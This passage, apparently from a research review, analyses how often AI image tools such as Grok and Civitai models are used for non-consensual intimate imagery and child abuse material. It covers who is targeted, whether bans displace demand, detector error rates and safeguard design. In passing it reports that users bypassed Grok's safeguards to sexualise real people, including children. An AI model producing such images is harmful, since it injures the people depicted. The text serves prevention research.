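| 0.5% | 100 | About 19,000 |
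| 0.027% | 5 | About 360,000 |
| 0.01% | 2 | About 960,000 |

The Center's sample was therefore about the right size to estimate the rate it found on Grok, but it would have been far too small to estimate a rate as low as Civitai's.

A larger sample doesn't remove the detector's errors. If a researcher scans a million images, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive, and the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 1,000 harmless images and at most 100 abusive ones. Someone then has to look at all the flagged images to separate the two, and this may be illegal when the search is for sexual images of children.

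### Legal and ethical limits

Many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including realistic AI-made ones, and a research purpose is not always a defence. A researcher who tests whether a model can produce such an image may therefore commit a crime if the test succeeds. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists legal ambiguity about such tests as one of the main difficulties in assessing image and video models. Another is the lack of standard evaluation data, which is hard to fix because researchers can't freely share abuse images.

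Developers therefore use substitutes. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, tests its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity. It also worked with a UK police unit that tried to get such material from Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not. The adult prompts are an imperfect substitute. A model's failure to produce adult content is reassuring, but a model that can draw naked adults may or may not be able to combine that ability with what it has learned about children.

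Researchers who study public data also limit what people look at. Wang and colleagues had two experts check a sample of generated images but excluded the category for minors, so their evidence that the automatic scores were reliable doesn't cover that category. AI Forensics passed suspected abuse material from Grok to French regulators and to an organisation that specialises in reporting it. These precautions are sensible because viewing the material can harm reviewers and circulating it can harm the children shown. However, other researchers can't recheck the labels as easily as they could with harmless prompts.

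Africa, Heine and colleagues' method looks for signs of abusive training in an adapter's file without generating any images. Companies can also count prompts without sharing them. If Civitai published the number of requests and separate accounts behind its 338,292 violating prompts, outsiders could calculate both a prompt rate and a user rate.

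## Who makes the requests, and who is depicted?

In most public records, a few accounts produce much of the abusive material, while many others appear only once. About 81% to 96% of the people depicted are women. Ordinary people are often targeted on sites that allow this, but nobody has yet shown that abuse has shifted from celebrities to them.

### Busy accounts and one-time users

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai, uploaded by 2,804 accounts, an average of 12 each. Nearly half of those accounts (1,397) uploaded just one model, and together they supplied 4% of the total. The others averaged about 23 models, and one uploaded 975.

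Requests for likenesses on Civitai's bounty board were also spread unevenly among requesters. Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active 20% of requesters posted 56% of the bounties for real people. They summarise this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone posts equally often and close to 1 if one person posts nearly everything. It was 0.45 for bounties seeking a real person, 0.41 for safe-for-work bounties and 0.37 for NSFW ones.

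These differences are modest, and chance may explain part of them. There were only 323 bounties for real people. The less active 80% of requesters posted 44% of these, or about 142, and each requester posted at least one, so there were at most about 180 requesters. A few prolific requesters could therefore change the coefficient noticeably.

The pattern was similar on Grok, where Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 confirmed cases of NCII to 839 users, 4.2% of those who had asked for an image:

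| Users | Number | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more, outside the top nine | 161 | 548 | 35.9% |
| The nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20.2% |

The 170 users with more than one case (20.3% of the 839) accounted for 56.2% of cases. These counts imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.39, close to the figure for bounties. The same calculation gives at least 0.47 for Civitai's uploaders. Both figures are minimums because the calculation treats everyone within each group as equally active.

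Han and colleagues found that 657 users had uploaded over 95% of the videos on MrDeepFakes. These users were about 35% of the 1,880 who had posted a video. Han and colleagues describe them as 0.1% of the site's users, but that is a share of some 600,000 registered profiles, most of which had never uploaded anything. Buying was much less concentrated. Over 90% of the 707 buyers made only one public request, though some may have later dealt privately with a seller they liked.

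Concentration on 4chan is harder to measure because 91% of posts are anonymous. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named providers who had each posted at least five items of NCII. These 61 supplied 21% of all items, and one posted 780. An anonymous provider could have posted as many without anyone noticing.

### What action against repeat accounts could achieve

Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning developers who upload many likeness models, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a site could use frequent requests to help decide which accounts to review first. We can roughly estimate from the Grok figures how much these measures would help.

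If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed case, the 839 first cases would still have happened, but the other 687 would not, a reduction of 45%. The 56.2% figure overstates the benefit because it includes each repeat user's first case. Suspending users after their second case would have prevented 517 cases, or 34%. Both estimates assume that X detects every case immediately and that nobody returns with a new account.

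The remaining cases come from many users who each make few requests, and a rule that depends on past behaviour can't stop someone's first request. Requests may also be more concentrated than they look, because one person can hold several accounts. Extra accounts also let a suspended user continue.

Short samples also make some repeat users look like one-time users. If everyone who misuses Grok made ten abusive requests and a study captured one conversation in 20, about 40% of these users would appear in the study's abusive cases, and 79% of those would appear exactly once. Fontana and colleagues observed almost the same share of one-time users, 80%. This doesn't show that Grok's one-time users were really repeat users, but a partial sample can't rule it out. If many of them were, suspensions would prevent more than 45% of cases.

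The 4.2% figure has a similar weakness. A user whose abusive requests all fell outside the sample counts as harmless, so the true share of sampled users who made such requests is at least 4.2% and may be much higher.

On Civitai, the number of models an account has uploaded is a poor guide to how much banning it would achieve. A single popular model can attract more downloads than hundreds of obscure ones, so someone who uploaded only once may matter more than a prolific uploader. Adding up downloads by uploader would show which accounts matter most.

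### Most of those depicted are women

| Record | What the study counted | Women |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, to November 2023 | The 1,942 people depicted most often | 95.3% |
| Civitai and Hugging Face, to December 2024 | About 2,080 hand-labelled likeness models | 96.4% |
| Civitai bounties, October 2023 to January 2025 | 323 requests for a real person | 89.5% |
| Grok on X, February to March 2026 | About 1,820 depictions in confirmed NCII | 80.9% |

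The figure for Grok is the share of people who looked feminine in the picture, because the researchers couldn't know anyone's gender identity. Labelling errors can't explain why this figure is lower than the others, because the labelling model matched the annotators' final judgement 99.5% of the time and the annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other.

Grok's ease of use is a more likely reason. A likeness adapter takes some work to make, while anyone with access to Grok could sexualise a politician in one reply, as a joke or an insult. Politicians were 5.3% of the people depicted. A breakdown of public roles by gender would help test this explanation. A difference in dates is a less likely reason, because women also made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' sample, which was taken during the surge.

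Downloads on Civitai were slightly more skewed towards women than uploads were. In the hand-labelled sample, models of women received 98.4% of downloads. The imbalance may also sustain itself. Han and colleagues found that some buyers were willing to pay more for videos of men, but collections of men's faces and matching bodies were harder to find because so few people had made them.

### Fame depends on where researchers look

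Entertainers are the people most often depicted on the model-sharing sites. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 46 depicted people who worked in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. Actors were also the largest group in the bounties and on MrDeepFakes.

Wagner and Cetinic looked beyond the most popular models. They asked three language models to identify the person depicted by each likeness adapter on Civitai, and kept a name only if at least two agreed on both the name and the person's country. This left 8,243 people. Actors were again the most common group among both women and men, followed by performers in pornography among women and public figures among men.

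That method can only identify people with a public record, as Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge. If someone uploaded an adapter of a colleague, the language models would probably not recognise her, so the results would omit her. Uploaders also have less reason to share such an adapter, because few strangers would want it. These catalogues are therefore poor evidence of how often people target someone they know.

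The "celebrity" tag on Civitai is also used loosely. More than 1,100 of the models with that tag also had a tag for Instagram, and at least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Grok's users could work from any photograph on X, and the people they targeted were more varied:

| Public role | Share of people depicted |
|---|---|
| Content creator | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 23.9% |
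| Private individual | 22.7% |
| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 6.2% |
| Politician | 5.3% |

These shares are much less reliable than the gender figures. Two annotators who labelled a sample often disagreed about public role (chance-corrected agreement was 0.441), and the model that produced the shares matched their final judgement only 52% of the time. It is hard to tell from a picture and a short profile whether a woman is a private individual or earns money from her posts.

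The true share of private individuals could be well above or below 22.7%, because the three categories the model confused most (private individuals, content creators and "other") make up 64.5% of the total. Fontana and colleagues consider the 22.7% conservative because the model may have put some private individuals in other categories, but it may also have labelled some content creators as private individuals.

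### Has abuse moved from celebrities to ordinary people?

Cui and colleagues report that non-celebrities made up 55.8% of targets on 4chan in early 2026, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. They conclude that abuse increasingly affects people in users' own social circles.

They give no source for the 4.7%, and it may be a misreading. Han and colleagues found that 95.3% of the people they checked on MrDeepFakes were women, which leaves 4.7% who were not. The introduction to their paper describes the 95.3% as "women actors and musicians", so a reader could mistake the remaining 4.7% for non-celebrities.

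The more relevant figure from MrDeepFakes is 14%. The site allowed only celebrities, which for Instagram meant people with over 100,000 followers, but 271 of the 1,942 people checked fell far below its thresholds, and 29 of them had no online presence that the researchers could find. These included 38 newscasters with little or no following, who appeared in over 300 videos posted by just two users. The true share of non-celebrities was probably higher, because the researchers checked only the half of the site's targets who appeared most often. (Some targets may also have deleted their accounts after the abuse, which would make them look less famous than they had been.)

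The 55.8%, which is a share of images and videos rather than of people, is also uncertain. The classifier that separated celebrities from others was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. The researchers also counted every sexual image that their detector labeled fully AI-generated as a picture of a real target, so a picture of an invented woman would count as a non-celebrity.

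Requests are better evidence, because they usually include a photograph of the person. About 75% were for non-celebrities, although the same classifier labelled most of the photographs. Providers' preferences may have raised this share, since some refused to depict celebrities. Some of the non-celebrities could also be strangers whose photographs the requesters found online, rather than people they know.

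Even with perfect labels, comparing MrDeepFakes in 2023 with 4chan in 2026 would not separate change over time from the difference in the sites' rules. Some people already wanted pictures of acquaintances in 2023. In eight of the 263 paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer openly said the target was not a celebrity, despite the site's ban on such targets. In two of those eight, the buyer described someone from their own life, and sellers made offers on both.

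Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a large forum, which they don't name, whose section for fakes allows only depictions of people who meet a standard of fame. By the time of their study, 12,151 users had contributed to that section, over six times as many as had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes. A researcher who looked only at that section would wrongly conclude that abuse still centres on celebrities.

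Surveys avoid this problem because they don't depend on any site's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. That is about 350 people, presumably almost none of them famous. The true share could be higher, since many victims never find out. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, though many students may have heard about the same case. Both surveys are good evidence that ordinary people are targets, but neither can show a trend on its own.

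The number of ordinary victims has plausibly grown, because tools that need only one photograph removed the main technical advantage of targeting celebrities. But "moved" also implies that celebrities are targeted less than before, and there is little sign of that. The 4chan board received 4,261 requests for celebrities in 41 days, over three times the total number of public deepfake requests that Han and colleagues collected from MrDeepFakes.

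A better test would apply one classifier to requests from the same 4chan board in different years. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have collected nearly 500,000 archived posts from the board, dated November 2024 to September 2025. They didn't collect the photographs, and most of the requests can't be classified without them, so the test depends on whether the photographs still exist.

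## Is demand fixed, or do tools and rules change it?

In spring 2025, Civitai tightened its rules and MrDeepFakes closed. Volunteers copied thousands of banned models to other sites, and activity rose on three other forums that carry sexual fakes. Some of the demand therefore moved to other sites, but nobody knows whether all of it did, because no study has counted activity across every site before and after a restriction. Evidence from new tools suggests that the number of people who misuse AI also depends on how easy it is to do.

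### What the two views predict

One view is that a fairly fixed number of people want abusive images and will make the effort to get them, so closing a site only sends them elsewhere. The other is that easy tools create much of the demand, and many people would lose interest if an image took an hour to make instead of a minute.

| Event | If demand is fixed | If ease creates demand |
|---|---|---|
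| A large site closes | Other sites gain about as much as it lost | Other sites gain less than it lost |
| An easier tool appears | People switch to it, and the total hardly changes | The total rises, with many first-time users |
| A developer makes a model worse at nudity | People use another model | Some people switch and others stop |

Whether demand is fixed or changes with tools and rules, other sites should gain requests when one closes. Suppose a site that handles 1,000 requests a week shuts down. Other sites gain 1,000 requests a week if all its users move, and 600 if 400 of the requests stop. A researcher who watches only the other sites sees an increase either way, and can't tell which view is right without knowing how many requests the closed site handled.

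The two views could both be partly right, because people's private wishes may stay the same while tools and rules change how many people act on them. Posts, prompts and downloads record only those acts. The acts also cause the harm, so a rule that stops half of them does a lot of good even if nobody's wishes change.

### How Civitai's rules changed

Civitai restricted requests first, banning bounties for depictions of real people between 17 and 22 August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They don't compare the number of requests before and after the ban, so it may have reduced requests without ending them. Civitai's notice about "worksafe" images was missing from about 14% of the safe-for-work requests for a real person and from 42% (10 of 24) of the explicit ones.

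On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its site-wide rules. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, under pressure from payment processors. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, but did not yet ban them.

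A month later, Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person, including innocent ones and film characters with a recognisable actor's face. Civitai said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with payment companies. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the EU's AI Act. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, noted that all 35,000 likeness models they had studied would disappear from the site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper production of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

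Civitai left open the possibility of allowing likeness models again once it could verify consent. The ban appears to remain in force, and in April 2026 Civitai moved all mature content to a separate site, according to TechTactician. At the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues still counted 10,678 models on Civitai advertised for uses that at least one major site restricts. That was more than on any of the other seven sites they studied, though Civitai allows many of these uses.

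### What happened to the banned models

People started copying models almost immediately after Civitai's announcement. In Wang and colleagues' data, new entries spiked most in April 2025. A single archive site accounted for 62% of that month's entries, and 79% of those arrived on 24 April, the day after the announcement. The paper doesn't give the archive site's count for that day, but it must have been at least about 580, because another 451 of the month's entries were on Civitai itself.

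Such a spike doesn't require many people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 backup files linked from the archive to only 424 accounts. Copying is also partly routine. About 41% of all models in the sample, banned or not, were mirrored from elsewhere.

New uploads to Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues conclude that the April rule change had little effect on uploads, but these counts are a poor test of that. Civitai permits the most common use in the counts, sexualised poses, so the total would have stayed nearly flat even if uploaders had obeyed the new rules completely. The April count may also be too low. If the researchers collected it after Civitai's removals, it leaves out April uploads that Civitai deleted in May, which would hide part of any fall.

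Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models. Using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face in July 2025, so volunteers had saved roughly a tenth there within two months. The volunteers were still adding more, and other sites may have held further copies.

Wang and colleagues report that 11.99% of the models they found, about 2,870 of 23,947, were still available after their original site had banned them. This isn't a survival rate for banned models, because a model that Civitai deleted and nobody copied would not be in the sample. The 2,870 survivors would mean that bans almost always fail if sites had banned 3,000 models, but that bans remove 95% of models from view if sites had banned 60,000.

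A surviving file also doesn't show that as many people still use it. Volunteers could save all of a site's models, but only a few of its former users might look for the copies, which were hard to find by ordinary search. On the other hand, a small share of the files can serve a large share of the users. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai were 0.3% of the total but had about a tenth of the downloads, so volunteers who saved the most popular tenth would have preserved much more than a tenth of the use. People who already had a model on their own computers could also keep using it. To measure displacement, researchers would need download counts for each copy after the original disappeared, and no published study has them.

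People who left Civitai could still find tools for undressing people on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) says the result covers the majority of the site's models, which is a far broader claim than seven tools out of nine. The test does not show how many people moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

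### Three forums after MrDeepFakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied people's activity instead of files. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made its enactment almost certain. MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May, saying a "critical service provider" had ended its service. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and examined what happened next on 4chan's adult request board and two large forums they don't name. Their data run from November 2024 to September 2025.

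A forum's traffic changes for many reasons, so simply comparing the number of posts before and after the shock would mislead. The researchers therefore used synthetic control, which estimates how many posts a section would have received without the shock. The estimate is a weighted average of posts in other sections of the same forum, in this case ones for other kinds of pornography. The method chooses weights that make this average follow the section of interest as closely as possible before the shock. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. They stay fixed after the shock, and the gap between the real section and the average is then the estimated effect.

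Suppose a section for fakes gets 1,500 posts a week before the shock, while two ordinary sections get 1,000 and 3,000. Weighting the ordinary sections by 0.75 and 0.25 reproduces the 1,500. If they later get 1,100 and 3,400 posts, the prediction for the fakes section is 0.75 × 1,100 + 0.25 × 3,400 = 1,675. If the fakes section gets 2,400, the estimated effect is 725 extra posts a week.

The researchers ran a placebo test to see whether chance could produce such a gap. They repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the shock had been aimed at it. They then ranked all the sections by the average squared gap after the shock divided by the average squared gap before it. Dividing by the earlier gap keeps a section from ranking high just because its prediction was always poor. If the section of interest ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

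| Forum and section | Counted each week | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.10 |
| First unnamed forum, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| First unnamed forum, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Second unnamed forum, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Second unnamed forum, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
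| Second unnamed forum, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.53 |
| Second unnamed forum, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.17 |

The 4chan result is the largest and the least certain. With only ten boards to rank, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, so the result could not have met the usual standard of 0.05. The increase of 3,294 posts a week is large compared with the board's average of about 10,300 over the whole period, but it includes posts of every kind, not just requests. Cui and colleagues later classed only 21% of posts on the same board as requests for NCII. If that share also held in 2025, the rise would be about 690 requests a week.

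### What else could explain the rise

The vote and the closure came a week apart, and the data are weekly, so timing can't separate their effects. Those effects may also have been opposite. If the closure sent 1,000 posts a week to a forum while fear of the law deterred 300, posts there would still rise by 700 a week. A net rise therefore can't establish Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's claim that for many users "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". Their data also end before May 2026, the law's deadline for platforms to set up a removal process, so the study didn't test that part of the law.

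On the first unnamed forum, the rise began too early for either event to have started it. Posts in the fakes section began to exceed the predicted number in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was almost the same, at 763 posts a week. Users may have anticipated the US law or reacted to the British one, or something unrelated may have happened. The researchers accept that they can't tell these explanations apart with their method.

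An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. Posts on the request board and its synthetic counterpart did not return to their earlier trend until about 19 May. If all the boards had recovered at the same speed, the method would have cancelled out the effect of the outage. But people waiting for an image may have come back sooner than people who had only been browsing, which would be enough to create an early gap. The outage is a weaker explanation for the whole gap, which averages 3,294 posts over 23 weeks, because most of those weeks came after the recovery. Re-estimating the effect using only June to September would show how much of it depends on the first weeks.

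Better tools are a more serious alternative explanation, and the paper doesn't rule them out. Improved image and video generators make sexual fakes easier to produce, but not most of the material in the comparison sections. A good new generator in spring 2025 could therefore have widened the gap without any law or closure. The second unnamed forum offers some support for this, because its posts rose under the "AI-generated" tag, which can include invented people, but not significantly under "Fakes" or "Celebrities", the tags closer to NCII. Users may also have changed which tags they chose. Civitai's April and May changes also fell in the same weeks.

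Uploaders who moved from MrDeepFakes can also hardly account for all of the rise. By late 2023 that site had about 48,700 posts with media from 1,880 contributors, or roughly 160 posts a week since its launch in 2018. The fakes section of the first unnamed forum alone gained 737 a week. It also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes by 2023. These comparisons are rough, since MrDeepFakes may have been busier by 2025, and a contributor who returned after two months away counted as newly active. Even so, some of the rise probably came from people who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes and began to post elsewhere, or from activity growing for other reasons.

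Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure changed where people went "but not underlying demand". Their results are good evidence that the law's passage and the closure together did not lastingly reduce demand on these forums. They are much weaker evidence that total demand stayed the same, because nobody measured what disappeared with MrDeepFakes.

The paper also cites older cases of displacement. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community. In 2018, two large sex advertising sites closed within two weeks of new US laws, and within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visits.

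### Do easier tools create demand?

Grok is the clearest case for the view that tools and rules change demand. Its daily output of images rose about thirtyfold within days of the launch of one-click editing and a post by Musk. People's private wishes can't have changed that fast, although publicity may have mattered as much as easier editing.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies' choices predictably shape misuse. It compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April behind a website with filters, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people on a large scale. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August as a download with a filter that users could switch off, and communities making such images formed within months. The main US centre for missing and exploited children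 then received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. This increase fits the view that availability matters, though reports also rise when companies look harder for abuse.

Their most useful evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. The developer trained the first on web images that included pornography, filtered adult images out of the training data for the second, and appears to have let them back in for the third, SDXL. The researchers counted the versions of each that users had shared on Civitai. The number of other models below is calculated from their ratios.

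| Generation | NSFW models | Other models | NSFW models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, unfiltered | 37,075 | About 75,700 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, filtered | 186 | About 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL, apparently unfiltered | 19,015 | About 27,600 | 0.69 |

The gap was even larger in a search for explicit images, which returned 128 results for the second generation, against more than 179,000 for the first and 300,000 for SDXL. But the second generation was unpopular for everything. It had about 200 times fewer NSFW models than the first and about 80 times fewer other models, so only a factor of about 2.5 reflects a smaller share of sexual use. Filtering may have contributed to the model's unpopularity, since users complained online that it couldn't produce nudity. The model was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which people wanted for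 other reasons.

This case partly supports both views. Users could have retrained the second generation to draw nudity, but very few did, so a modest obstacle was enough to deter them from using that model. They didn't need to retrain it, because the first generation was still available. Filtering one model changed which tool people used, but there is no sign that it reduced the total number of sexual images. Filtering might reduce that total if developers applied it to every good model, or if the unfiltered models fell far behind in quality.

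For video, the evidence is more indirect. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video models on Reddit, Civitai and an archive. They divided each family's share of NSFW results by its share of other results, so a ratio above 1 means the family appears disproportionately in NSFW results. The most widely used family scored 2.54 on Reddit but only 1.04 among videos on Civitai, where people used it for nearly everything. Another scored 1.90 on Reddit but 0.89 among models on Civitai and the archive, so whether it looks disproportionately sexual depends on the site. Search results also count mentions rather than users, and some search terms were short abbreviations that could match unrelated posts.

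The researchers had to assume that a model popular for sexual content is also popular for NCII, because looking for NCII itself would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They recognise that cartoon pornography weakens this assumption, but saw no sign that any of the ten families was used mainly for it. A bigger problem is that sexual use is a poor guide to how often people copy someone's face. Relative to its sexual models, Flux attracted far more likeness models than Stable Diffusion did. The measure also did not predict the surge in sexualised images from Grok, which began in December 2025. Grok's video generator had scored only 0.58 on Reddit the month before.

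Kamachee and colleagues also draw on evidence from piracy. Determined people can always find a free copy, but one review they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Small obstacles change what many people do, but the comparison is limited because a film fan who gives up on piracy can buy the same film. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a colleague has no legal way to get it, and may try harder or settle for pornography that harms nobody. The researchers expect obstacles to work well against these images because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill.

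Demand may be fixed for some people and depend on tools and rules for others. People who regularly post on a forum for sexual fakes already know where else to go, and the forum data suggest that they carry on. A user who replied to one photograph on X because the button was there may never look for another tool. The many users who appear only once in the Grok data would fit this explanation, if they really used it only once. Researchers could test this by following the same X accounts before and after a restriction and counting how many stopped making requests.

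## How should these rates shape threat models and safeguards?

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they would try to do, how they could succeed and whom they would harm. Developers use one to decide which safeguards to build first. A simple form multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = number of requests × share that is abusive × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose an image service gets 10 million requests a month. Of these, 3% ask it to put a real adult in revealing clothes, and 0.01% ask for sexual images of a real child. Half of each kind succeed. If one picture of the first kind counts as 1 unit of harm and one of the second as 500, the order of the two categories reverses:

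| Category | Requests | Successes | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in revealing clothes (3%) | 300,000 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Sexual images of children (0.01%) | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |

The 500 is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure it. But because the first category is 300 times as common, the second causes more harm as long as each success is more than 300 times as bad. If the service already stops 95% of the requests for images of children but only half of the others, that threshold rises to 3,000.

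People can easily disagree about a harm's severity by a factor of ten, so the difference between a 3% and a 5% rate for Grok in early 2026 matters little by comparison. More precise rates will therefore seldom settle which of two very different harms deserves attention first. They are more useful for comparing similar harms or judging whether a safeguard worked.

The formula also applies differently to different published rates. Grok's 3% is the share of image conversations that ended in non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so it already includes the chance of success and should not be multiplied by it again. Civitai's 0.027% is a share of all requests, including those it blocked, so it does need to be multiplied by the chance of success.

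### What a threat model can't learn from public records

People who plan serious abuse have good reason to stay out of public logs, and one skilled person can do more damage than thousands of casual users. A threat model based only on these logs could therefore protect against careless people and miss the most dangerous ones. Logs also reflect the tools that existed when people wrote the prompts, so they are a poor guide to the misuse a new feature will make easy.

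This objection is right about rare, skilled and private misuse. More log data won't help with those threats, because the people behind them aren't in the logs. Developers need to know what a model can do and how much work it takes to remove its safeguards.

However, everyday abuse also causes a lot of harm, and public records are good at showing where it happens. AI Forensics argues that the company behind Grok can't call the surge unforeseeable, since plain requests were enough to cause it. A developer prepared only for skilled attackers would have missed all of it. It makes sense to use base rates to set priorities among common abuses, and to use severity and capability tests for rare ones.

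### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that makes few mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. If s is its sensitivity, c its specificity and t the true rate of abuse, then

share of alarms that are right = s × t / (s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t))

The table applies this to a million requests and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| True rate | Abusive requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
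|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 3% | 28,500 | 9,700 | 75% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The first three rows have almost the same number of false alarms and differ mainly in the number of real cases.

The detector used by Fontana and colleagues did somewhat worse than the 3% row. A human confirmed only 58% of the conversations it flagged. The 1,117 conversations the human rejected were 2.3% of all those not confirmed as NCII, which implies a specificity of about 97.7%.

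Whether a company should act on such alarms depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, H the harm of letting an abusive request through, and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Automatic blocking does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If 3% of requests are abusive, blocking flagged requests prevents more harm than it causes as long as an abusive picture is at least a third as bad as a mistaken refusal. If 0.1% are abusive, the picture must be about 11 times as bad, and at 0.01%, about 105 times. A refused user can usually reword the request or do without the picture, so sexual images of real people easily meet the threshold at 0.1%, and sexual images of children meet it at 0.01%. A company can therefore reasonably block flagged requests even when nine in ten of the flags are false alarms.

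Human review is harder to justify on those terms, because each false alarm takes up someone's time. At 99% specificity, a service with 100 million requests a month and a true misuse rate of 0.1% would get about 1.1 million alarms a month, 91% of them false. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 9,100 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 60 people. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the work to about 1,600 hours, and nearly half the alarms would be correct.

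Civitai seems to operate at or near that level. Its child safety warnings amounted to 0.14% of requests, so if each came from a separate request, its filter had a specificity of at least 99.8%. The filter's sensitivity is unknown, and a filter that raises few false alarms may do so by missing a lot of abuse.

Account penalties need the strongest evidence. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Suspending people after one alarm would therefore remove most of the service's active, innocent users. The chance of at least three false alarms is 8%, and the chance of at least five is 0.3%. Someone who makes ten abusive requests, however, would almost certainly trigger five alarms.

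Real errors aren't independent, though. A swimwear designer might set off the same false alarm every day. Counting alarms is a good way to choose which accounts to review, but a person should confirm the abuse before the company bans anyone or reports them to the police. Portnoff writes that Invoke, whose detector leans towards false alarms, filed a report for each of the 2,822 violating prompts it had counted by January 2025. Invoke says it reviews detections daily, which is essential with a detector like that.

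### Edits of real people's photographs

Most confirmed cases on Grok started from an existing photograph, and the text of the request often described only part of what the user wanted. Fontana and colleagues found two or more kinds of sexualising change in 75% of these conversations. In 28%, users asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a second picture of the outfit, which a text-only filter could miss.

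The study recommends checking each edit before it appears, using the original photograph, the request, any reference pictures and the result together. The check should also cover the whole conversation. A system that compares each picture only with the previous one could approve ten small changes that together undress someone, while a comparison with the original photograph would catch them. The study can't show how often people spread edits over many turns this way, because each of its records held at most three posts.

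The study's detector gives a rough idea of how a check like this would perform, because it processed the same material. Used as an automatic block, it would have stopped nearly all the NCII it could recognise, but also about one in 43 of the other image requests. Some of those were probably borderline, so refusing them might not be much of a loss.

Simpler filters can help in an emergency. CIR found that more than half of the abusive requests it collected in January 2026 used similar or repeated wording, though its keyword search probably inflated that share. It argues that X could have blocked those phrases quickly. But people adapt, and on 9 January CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok.

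The fall in minimal-attire images after X's restrictions suggests that safeguards on a live service can work, but this evidence covers only Grok's public account. A company that protects only the most visible way to use its model leaves people an easy alternative. In early January, CIR could use Grok's website without logging in, and a staff member got it to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini.

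### Checks on likeness adapters and evidence of consent

An adapter is easiest to stop when someone uploads it, before others have copied it. Civitai told Portnoff in early 2025 that it reviewed titles, descriptions and sample images but did not yet test what new models could generate. It said it lacked the automated tools and hardware, and planned a trial system that would run models on fixed prompts and scan the results. By then it had removed 198 models that it found could produce child sexual abuse material or other exploitative images of children, and had restored 15 with safeguards added.

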